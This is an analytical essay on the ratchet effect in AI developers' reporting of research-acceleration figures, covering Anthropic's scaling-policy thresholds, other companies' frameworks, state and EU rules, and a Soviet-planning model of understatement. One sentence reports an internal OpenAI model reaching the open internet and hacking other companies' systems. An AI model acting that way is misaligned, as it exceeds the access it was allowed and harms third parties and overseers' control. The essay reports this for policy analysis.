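# Ratchet effects in repeated reporting of AI research automation

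## How a reported research speedup can raise a developer's later obligations

The ratchet effect is the loss of effort or candour that occurs when high results now lead to harder targets or duties later. Economists have studied it in regulated industries and in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. It now matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable systems have begun to publish estimates of how much those systems speed up the companies' own research, and some policies and proposals attach heavier duties to higher estimates.

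Each period, a developer measures how much AI speeds up its research and reports a figure. A regulator uses the figure to revise its view of how fast the developer is moving and sets the next period's duties to match, for example by requiring more testing or tighter security. The developer knows this when it writes the report. Suppose its best estimate this year is 1.8, meaning that progress runs 1.8 times as fast as before, and the regulator will calculate next year's duties from whatever figure the developer reports. (The level that carries over in this way is the obligation base.) If the developer reports 1.5 instead, it will have lighter duties next year.

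Part of this loop is still hypothetical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) surveys the metrics that two companies had reported by October and notes that neither had proposed thresholds at which those metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a partial exception because its safety policy includes a doubled rate of progress as a threshold. Companies also disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, though they do not accuse any company of doing so.

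### What a speedup figure measures

The word "speedup" covers several quantities, and at a single company they can differ several-fold.

Researcher productivity here means how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, and it thought the real uplift in March was somewhat lower than the poll implied.

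The automation share is the fraction of a developer's research work that AI does with little human direction. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues explain that "leads" means AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. At the next level down, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. Counting that work too raises the share above 90%, so the choice of level affects the number more than six months of real change did. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation.

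The acceleration figure measures how fast the models themselves improve, which neither of these numbers does. It is a developer's reported estimate of how many times faster its AI progress runs than a stated baseline, so 2 means two years' progress in one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made an outside estimate in the same units after working on Anthropic's data for eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add, a developer would report 2 for its whole speedup and 1.8 for AI's contribution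 alone.

An invented laboratory shows why the quantities come apart. A research project there takes 40 hours, 20 of them spent on code and 20 on choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI now does the coding eight times faster, from high-level requests. The project takes 20 + 20/8 = 22.5 hours, and research productivity has risen by a factor of

40 / 22.5 ≈ 1.78.

The automation share is 50%, measured by the hours the tasks used to take. Progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because experiments also need computing power ("compute"), which the laboratory has not increased. If progress grows with the square root of research output, the acceleration figure is √1.78, or about 1.33. The laboratory could truthfully publish 8, 1.78, 50% or 1.33.

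The square root was an assumption, and informed people disagree about it. Thomas Kwa of METR, in an analysis of Anthropic's eightfold number that some METR colleagues dispute, stresses that faster coding can add only so much when other work is a strict bottleneck. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reads that as about 40-fold and objects that a fivefold acceleration of labour would probably be enough. If progress grows as productivity raised to a power *a*, Anthropic's estimate implies *a* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and the Redwood guess implies *a* = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43. With the staff poll's fourfold productivity estimate, these exponents give acceleration figures of 1.3 and 1.8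 respectively. (This treats "productivity uplift" and "labour acceleration" as the same thing, which they may not be.) A developer that wanted the lower figure could therefore get it by choosing the smaller exponent, without changing any survey responses.

### Four metrics from the catalogue

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and recommend reading them together because none tracks automation perfectly. Four of them show how much leeway a reporting company has.

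The easiest method is the staff survey, in which researchers say what percentage speedup AI gives them on each type of task, or how many hours a week it saves. Their answers can be too high when a tool is new and too low once they are used to it, because they then expect more before they call something a boost. Once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job, so the survey no longer captures the gain.

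Time tracking avoids relying on memory and opinion. Software sorts what researchers do on screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output, and the company reports the mean and median share of time for each. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software cannot record time spent thinking about a problem on the way home, and the shares also change when a company changes its priorities.

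The capital share comes from the accounts:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100.

As AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should move from salaries to compute. A company that spends 60 on compute and 40 on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If the price of compute rises by half, the share rises to about 69% with no change in who does the research. A larger training run also raises the share without such a change.

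Compute efficiency is the measure closest to the acceleration figure. It is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a company that needs half as much as last year has doubled its efficiency. Gains are hard to attribute to AI researchers because better data or larger training runs can also produce them. The metric also doesn't capture the best achievable score, which may stay at 75% on a test even as reaching 50% takes less compute every year.

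When a developer's duties would begin also depends on the metric they are tied to. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people for one step, such as setting the overall direction. Its automation share is high, but its progress has barely sped up. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the share. Such a company would take on duties early if they were tied to the automation share, but might not take them on until very late if they were tied to the acceleration figure.

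### The regulator as principal, the developer as agent

Economists analyse loops of this kind with agency theory, in which a principal sets the terms and an agent acts under them. Here the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. When a developer writes its own rule, as Anthropic has, its board and whoever can hold it to that rule share the principal's role.

The agent has private information, meaning it knows things the principal does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a sense of the scale. Although METR had unusually deep access, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sound, but the redactions leave outside readers unable to check the conclusion. Much of the redacted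 material also had several plausible interpretations, so the developer has better evidence than outside readers but is still some way from knowing the true figure.

Discounting describes how much the agent cares about later periods. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 gives the present value of a cost of 1 that falls next year. If a high report brings a duty costing *D* in every later year, its weight today is

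δ*D* / (1 − δ).

Suppose a high figure is worth 30 to the developer now, because impressive results help it recruit staff and sell products, and the resulting duty would cost 5 a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the future cost is equivalent to 45 today, so the developer prefers to understate the figure. With δ = 0.5, it is equivalent to only 5, so the developer publishes the high figure. If the duty lasted a single year, the developer would publish the high figure in both cases. The ratchet effect therefore requires a developer that gives enough weight to future costs and expects the duty to last. Without penalties or verification, the immediate benefit of 30 is the developer's only incentive in this example to report a high figure.

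A regulator might try to remove a developer's motive to underreport its speedup by promising not to use the reports to raise the developer's obligations. A regulator's ability to bind itself to such a promise is called commitment, and it is hard to achieve. Once the regulator knows that the developer's speedup is 1.8, holding it to duties designed for 1.3 looks negligent, and the developer can foresee that the regulator will be under pressure to break its promise.

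If the regulator cannot commit to later obligations in advance, reports may stop being informative. For example, if two developers have true figures of 1.3 and 1.8 but both report 1.3, they pool, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. They separate if their reports reveal which is which. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a principal who revises the terms after seeing the agent's first-period performance. It finds that the ratchet effect leads to much pooling, and that when ability can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme separates the agents completely.

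### Lies, tightening rules and honest mistakes

The ratchet effect arises because what a developer reports this year can raise its obligations next year. Fixing next year's obligations before the developer reports this year would therefore remove the effect. The developer might still lie to pass a test that has consequences this year, because that incentive doesn't depend on later obligations.

In everyday speech, a "ratchet" is anything that moves only one way, including regulation that only tightens. A law that raised security standards every January, regardless of what developers reported, would be a ratchet in that sense, but it would give nobody a reason to understate. The economists' ratchet effect does not require one-way rules either. If a regulator eases duties after a low report, developers have a stronger motive to understate, because they can then lighten their existing duties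 as well as avoid new ones.

Honest error is harder to rule out. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the periodic document in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. It criticised the staff survey behind that section for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. That mistake points towards less automation, but carelessness alone could explain it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it judged the evidence inadequate. Distinguishing carelessness from strategic understatement takes more than one report, because careless errors should fall on both sides of the truth over time, while strategic estimates should tend to be too low, and increasingly so as the developer approaches the threshold for heavier duties.

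Wide uncertainty also makes understatement harder to identify. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When defensible estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, two careful teams can land on opposite sides of a threshold of 2. Strictly, understatement means reporting below one's own best estimate. If a developer picks the reasonable analysis that gives the lowest speedup, outsiders can't tell whether it is understating without knowing what its staff believed.

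### False reports and real restraint

A developer can also keep its reported speedup low by limiting the actual speedup. It could delay giving a new model to its researchers, or keep people on work that AI could do. The report would be accurate, but the ratchet effect would still be present because fear of later obligations would have changed what the developer did.

When factory workers hold back to avoid higher targets, the textbook harm is that they produce less of something the planner wants. An AI regulator may welcome slower research, in which case a developer that holds back is doing something close to what the duties were meant to achieve. A developer that falsely understates its speedup, however, continues research at full speed under rules written for a slower company. Holding back can still do harm, because AI can also speed up safety research, and a developer that slows all its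 research delays that work too. The developer may also hold back only in the activities that the metric covers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its automation figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A fall caused by such coordination would not be a sign of a ratchet effect.

Restraint also sacrifices more research productivity as automation advances. Pistillo and colleagues make the general point that each further step towards full automation yields a larger speedup than the last, because the remaining human steps slow the whole process. In the invented laboratory, where AI does its part eight times faster, moving from 50% to 60% automation raises research productivity from 1.78 to 2.11. Moving from 80% to 90% raises it from 3.33 to 4.71, about four times the gain for the same ten points.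 Understating the reported figure has no greater downside at 90% than at 50%, unless the chance of discovery has risen. If developers still have a reason to look slow, they will probably rely less on restraint over time and more on the wording of the report.

The published figure cannot show which of the two has happened, but other records might. One metric that Chan and colleagues list is how a company divides its compute among activities, including how much its own AI agents use. If a developer was really holding back, its agents' compute use should grow little. Fast growth while the reported acceleration stayed flat would need explaining, but the explanation could be innocent, since the agents may be busy while a human bottleneck or a shortage of compute for experiments holds back progress.

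## Which rules and proposals tie duties to research acceleration

No law in force in the United States or the European Union calculates a developer's duties from a reported acceleration figure. The closest example in operation is Anthropic's company policy, which sets a threshold at double the baseline rate of progress and attaches some consequences to it. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Other developers have comparable policies, U.S. state and European rules require more general reports about risk, and several proposals would go further.

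### The two tests in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026).

One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is full substitution, which means its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in early November Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model did not seem close to this.

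The other is the dramatic-acceleration threshold. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or compute, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate takes far more than twice the usual yearly improvement. In Anthropic's example, a developer at the baseline triples its compute in a year and also triples its algorithmic efficiency (how much it gets out of each unit of compute), for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer moving at double speed needs roughly an 81-fold scaleup in one year. With that baseline, a measured yearly scaleup *S* converts into an acceleration figure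 of

ln *S* / ln 9.

A developer that doubled its yearly scaleup from 9 to 18 would have an acceleration figure of only about 1.32. A developer with a figure of 1.8 would have a scaleup of 52. Its reported figure would be only a tenth below the threshold, but its effective scaleup would be more than a third below the level the threshold implies.

Progress has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Suppose Anthropic would expect a 9-fold scaleup per year but had once sustained 12-fold. Doubling a rate means squaring the yearly factor, so an 81-fold year would be double the expected rate, but Anthropic would stay below the threshold until it reached 144-fold. Both rates require judgement, because nobody can measure how fast progress would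 have been without AI, and the observed rate depends on which past years count as free of significant AI contributions.

The comparison with past progress also excludes one kind of doubling. If research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of self-reinforcing improvement, and a steady trend is weak evidence of that.

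Both baseline rates exclude AI's contribution, so neither rises when Anthropic reports a speedup due to AI. The threshold therefore stays at 2 unless the company rewrites the policy. The incentive to understate the speedup is strongest near 2. A developer whose best estimate was 1.3 would gain nothing under this rule by reporting 1.2.

The word "expect" mattered in November, when Anthropic said in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. A private forecast is harder for outsiders to dispute than a measured figure with available data.

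### Anthropic makes the finding itself

Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has crossed it. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. Anthropic must discuss in the report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold, but the policy does not require it to publish an acceleration figure. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models already covered, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

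Anthropic's internal experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, then make the final decision. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create.

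The people who decide are subject to some checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The trust can request an external review, and roughly once a year an outside party examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The employees who receive the report are probably the most useful check on understatement, because some of them would know the company's best estimate. Still, the chief executive and the same officer can propose a different threshold, which the board can approve after consulting the trust. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that Anthropic has always been able to revise its commitments.

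### What follows when Anthropic crosses

The firmest consequence of crossing Anthropic's automated-research threshold is external review. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, the model counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers it. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees the report with almost nothing withheld. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can disagree in public, but the policy gives it no power to stop a model.

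Compulsory review begins only after Anthropic has made the finding that most needs checking. A developer could avoid review by concluding that its acceleration figure was 1.9. Anthropic has not used the rule this way so far. It gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report months before it declared the threshold met.

November's finding also exposed a gap in the wording. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a model crosses the threshold, but the finding concerned future models and the overall rate of progress. On a literal reading, Anthropic can cross the threshold before it has a highly capable model, and review would then remain optional. This may matter little in practice, since Anthropic separately plans to submit its reports to outside review at this threshold.

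That plan is part of a longer list of safeguards. Anthropic intends to run unusually ambitious security research projects. It also aims to log all critical AI development centrally and have AI search the logs for threats, including those from its own staff and AI systems. It would systematically assess Claude's alignment, partly by examining the model's internal workings. And it wants its internal testing to find more "jailbreaks" (ways to get around a model's safeguards) than all participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined.

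Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards.

A developer that already does some of the required work before the duties apply has less reason to understate, because a high report adds only the cost of the remaining work. In the earlier example, a high figure was worth 30 to the developer and brought duties costing 5 a year. If the developer already spends 4 of that 5 voluntarily, crossing the threshold adds only 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future cost falls from 45 to 9, below the 30 gained, so the developer would rather publish the high figure.

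Anthropic recommends much heavier measures for the whole industry at the same threshold. These include protecting models against theft by top-tier states, probably to about the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Developers would also need controls that prevent even a chief executive from misusing a model, and a strong argument that their models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally. If a government made them compulsory at an acceleration figure of 2, reporting that figure would place a much heavier burden on a developer.

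Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match their level of risk reduction and delay as needed until it does. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on this point. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

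The first of these commitments seems unlikely to apply often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in an essay that Constantin (2026) covers in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. With rivals that close, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. The commitment would give a stronger reason to understate if one company pulled far ahead.

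The policy has no rule for a later fall in the rate of progress. If Anthropic measured 2.1 one year and 1.6 the next, it would be unclear from the policy whether it could relax its safeguards. Its duty to delay while in the lead ends when it loses the lead, whatever the acceleration figure. Compulsory review applies report by report, so it could lapse if a later report covered no highly capable model. This uncertainty makes crossing the threshold look more permanent to a developer deciding what to report, and a duty that may last for years matters more to that decision than one that will end when progress slows.

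### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's threshold for extreme acceleration is higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that help each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" level covers fully automated AI research. One sign of this is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is an acceleration figure of 5 against a 2024 baseline. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

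The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of the company's research teams. The company itself judges whether a model has reached either level, and the main response is tighter security for the model.

The three companies therefore have different tests for what sounds like the same event. Leaving aside disputes about the baselines, a laboratory with a true acceleration figure of 3 would be past Anthropic's level but well short of OpenAI's highest one. A regulator that made each company's own threshold legally binding would impose heavier duties on the company that had chosen the lower number.

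### State laws and the European code

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws adopted the practice of writing and publishing a framework, but not a common threshold for research acceleration.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require leading developers to publish frameworks that also apply to models they use only internally. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. IFP also says that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

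California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Developers write these assessments themselves, and finding greater risk does not automatically add to their duties. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A developer already above both thresholds would therefore have the same duties if it doubled its rate of progress, and one below both would have none under these provisions, however fast it progressed.

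SB 53 could still make understatement riskier. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report activities by their employer that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger. A company that invented a figure would risk liability, but because the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, a company that chose the lowest of several defensible estimates would probably be hard to prosecute.

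The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter define their own tiers of systemic risk, assess their most capable models against them, and send reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The capabilities they must consider include automated AI research. The Act presumes that a model needs this extra attention once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so here too the scale of training brings a company under the rules. The AI Office can press a company about its risk assessment, but it has no schedule that sets duties according to an acceleration figure.

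### Bills and proposals in the United States

Two bills before Congress would give the government more information about internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to setting a threshold for acceleration. According to IFP, it would require reports about an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. The bill does not quantify "materially", so a developer could argue that a 20% speedup was immaterial. A developer could also argue that a model had not acted unprompted because an employee had given it instructions.

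IFP's own proposals would put more of the loop in place. It wants companies to publish a wide range of measurements, including how quickly their models are improving and what drives the improvement. It also wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a given level triggers a response. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider steering researchers and computing power away from automated AI research and towards safety, society's resilience or wider use of existing AI.

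IFP does not think current automation justifies such steps, and does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now. It also opposes a legal mandate to publish the technical measurements. This avoids burdening companies before the risks are clear, but a future threshold would then depend on voluntary data. A company that disliked the trend in its numbers could stop publishing them, which is easier than falsifying them.

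In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a federal law with stronger powers (Amodei, 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a commentary on the essay (Parekh, 2026). Government testers or licensed third parties could block releases and internal training, and developers could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This would take the final decision away from the developer, who keeps it under Anthropic's current policy.

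The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days and may lengthen the period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh adds that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. He also reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Constantin notes that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold. However, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not include the waiting period in its list of consequences, so the timing does not show that meeting the threshold triggered it.

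A new model starts this waiting period whatever acceleration figure the company reports, but the wait becomes more burdensome as progress speeds up. If a developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait lets it use each model for capability research for 88% of the time until the next one arrives, and a 60-day wait for 50%. If AI shortened the cycle to 60 days, those shares would fall to 77% and zero, and under the longer wait the developer's researchers would always be working with an older model. The developer could still gain by arguing that a new model was not significantly more capable than the last.

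### Which parts of the loop are still hypothetical

Three developers have written thresholds for themselves, and one says it has crossed its own. But no public authority receives an acceleration figure every period and recalculates the developer's duties from it. There is therefore no legal obligation base, no adjustment rate to set how far next year's duties would move after a high report, and no legal rule on how quickly they would ease after a low one.

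A developer may still have reason to be careful with its figures. Thresholds in a future law would probably draw on the measurements companies publish now, and a company that reports 1.8 today makes it harder to argue later that duties should begin only at 3. This incentive depends on the developer thinking such a law is likely and expecting lawmakers to remember what it reported. It is weaker than it would be under a rule already in force, because the report may never hurt the developer.

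## Targets set from last year's result: the planning model applied to reports

Soviet planners used the output a factory reported each period, its "achieved level", as the starting point for its next target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described some version of this practice as nearly universal in economic planning and worked out how it affects a manager's incentives. AI regulation does not yet have this complete loop from report to target, but with small changes the same mathematics gives the amount by which a developer would understate a reported speedup.

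### How Soviet managers hid capacity

*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) separates two problems that planners faced. Before planners set a target, a manager gained by persuading them that the factory could produce little. After they set it, the manager had a reason to hold back actual output, because this year's result would affect next year's target. Only holding back output is a ratchet effect, since managers would have gained from understating capacity even under a one-year plan.

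Weitzman thought talking down capacity was probably the more important of the two. He also noticed that a factory with an impossible target might be tempted to miss it badly, since a very poor result could bring an easier target next time. A 1971 reform that paid larger bonuses for more ambitious targets reduced the holding back but did not end it.

An AI developer's report is a statement, like the manager's plea to the planners, so the developer can slant it without reducing output. But it also affects the next year's duties, as the factory's result did.

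Fyodor Kushnirsky worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under the Soviet state planning committee before he emigrated. His draft monograph *Soviet Planning* (1982) describes how managers reported unfinished goods, which at the time counted towards a factory's gross output. They understated the volume when the planners drew up the plan and overstated it in the accounts afterwards, so the direction of the misreporting depended on what the number would be used for.

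A Soviet factory director who fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, according to earlier research cited in Harrison (2010). Harrison's study, *Forging Success*, uses court and party archives to examine Soviet accounting fraud, and in much of the false reporting it covers, managers added fictional goods to reach the target. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence that managers hid their capacity, but weaker evidence that they understated their output. An AI developer under an acceleration rule would have no plan to fulfil, so it would lack this reason to exaggerate.

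### What one more unit is worth to a manager

In Weitzman's model, the planners follow a fixed rule:

next target = old target + fixed step + λ × (result − old target).

The adjustment rate λ is the fraction of the gap between the result and the old target that the planners add to the next target. Suppose the target is 100, the fixed step is 2 and λ is 0.5. A factory that produces 100 gets a target of 102 next year, and one that produces 110 gets a target of 107.

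The manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target and loses *b* for each unit below, so one more unit earns *b* this year. It also raises next year's target by λ, which costs the manager *b*λ. The effect then fades, because only a fraction 1 − λ of each year's target carries over to the next. The target is higher by λ(1 − λ) after two years and by λ(1 − λ)² after three.

With an interest rate *r*, a loss of 1 next year counts as 1/(1 + *r*) today, so *r* = 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor δ of about 0.91. The future losses from one more unit add up to

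*b*λ/(1 + *r*) + *b*λ(1 − λ)/(1 + *r*)² + *b*λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *b*λ/(*r* + λ).

(Each term is (1 − λ)/(1 + *r*) times the one before, so this is an ordinary geometric series.) Subtracting the losses from the bonus leaves the lasting reward for one more unit:

*b* − *b*λ/(*r* + λ) = *b* · *r*/(*r* + λ).

If the bonus is 6 roubles a unit, λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the manager eventually loses 5 of the 6 roubles to higher targets, leaving a lasting reward of 1 rouble. The manager therefore stops raising output when another unit takes 1 rouble's worth of effort, instead of the 6 roubles' worth it would take without the ratchet.

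The lasting reward depends on how strongly the target responds to results and how much the manager cares about later years. It does not depend on the level of the target or on the fixed step, which the manager faces whatever the factory produces. Doubling every target would make managers poorer without changing the reward for the next unit. If *r* were zero, the planners would eventually take back the entire bonus. However, the lasting reward never turns negative, so in this model the ratchet weakens the incentive to produce but does not reverse it.

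The manager can do this calculation because the planners stick to a known rule. But Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole observe in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that real planners typically revise the bonus scheme itself as they learn from a firm's performance.

### From factory output to a reported speedup

Suppose a regulator updated a developer's obligation base in the same way:

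next base = old base + fixed step + λ × (reported acceleration figure − old base).

This adaptation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Weitzman's article.

Let each full point on the obligation base cost the developer *k* a year in extra testing, security and delay. By the same sum as before, reporting one point more costs the developer

*k*λ/(*r* + λ)

in today's money. With *k* = 100, λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, that is about 83.

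The factory manager at least received a bonus in the year of the good result. In this version the developer gains nothing from a high figure, so the 83 is pure cost, and with no penalty for lying it would report the lowest number it could. Something has to pull the other way. Suppose a false report that misses the truth by *d* costs the developer

(*h*/2)*d*²,

where *h* measures how severely and how reliably false reports are punished, whether through fines, leaks by employees or lost trust. With *h* = 400, a miss of 0.1 costs 2 and a miss of 0.5 costs 50.

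Soviet evidence gives some support to the idea that the penalty rises faster than the size of the lie. Harrison reports that earlier researchers, relying largely on press reports and interviews with emigrants, agreed that small deceptions were common and that large ones were rare because they were dangerous. One emigrant said, "Nobody complains about small errors." Exposure depended heavily on insiders, and colleagues and superiors often retaliated against them. In the late 1950s the Communist Party's control commission investigated about 1,000 complaints a year, yet Harrison counts only 101 investigated complaints about plan fraud from 1943 to 1962. Harsh sentences that almost nobody receives would make *h* small in the formula.

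The developer keeps lowering its report until the added penalty equals the added saving. Lowering it slightly further adds *hd* to the penalty per point and saves *k*λ/(*r* + λ). The two are equal when

*d* = *k*λ / (*h*(*r* + λ)).

With the numbers above, *d* = 50/240, or about 0.21, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.9 reports 1.69. It expects to pay about 9 in penalties and save about 17 in later duties.

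This formula does not include the true figure, so a developer whose true figure is 1.3 would also understate it by 0.21. That developer would have no reason to understate under Anthropic's single threshold.

Doubling *h* or halving *k* halves the understatement. Slowing the adjustment has much less effect. If the regulator cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.25, the understatement falls only from 0.21 to 0.18, because each reported point adds less to the base but stays there longer. To get candid reports, the regulator would have to make the base respond very slowly. At λ = 0.05 the understatement is still 0.08, and the duties hardly follow the reports.

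The smooth penalty probably makes the regulator's position look stronger than it is, because it ignores the developer's freedom to choose among defensible methods. Suppose instead that misses of up to 0.3 carry no penalty and that the squared penalty applies only to the part beyond 0.3. The developer then understates by the full 0.3 plus another 0.21, so a true 1.9 is reported as 1.39. In this version, measurement uncertainty adds to the understatement one for one, and a larger *h* does not reduce the first 0.3.

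### Right trend, wrong level

If the formula doesn't change, the developer understates by the same amount every year. True figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are reported as 1.29, 1.49 and 1.69. The reports show the correct rise of 0.2 a year, although the percentage growth looks slightly too fast because the starting point is too low. At that pace, the reported figure would reach 2 about a year after the true one.

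Western economists once relied on a similar argument to measure Soviet growth. Harrison recounts Alec Nove's 1956 "law of equal cheating". Nove argued that managers had no reason to falsify more in one year than in another, so false reports would distort the level of reported output but not its growth rate. Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield doubted this because they suspected that managers cheated more when plans were more ambitious. Nobody had tested Nove's law against hard evidence, and Harrison adds that managers may also have become better at fraud with practice.

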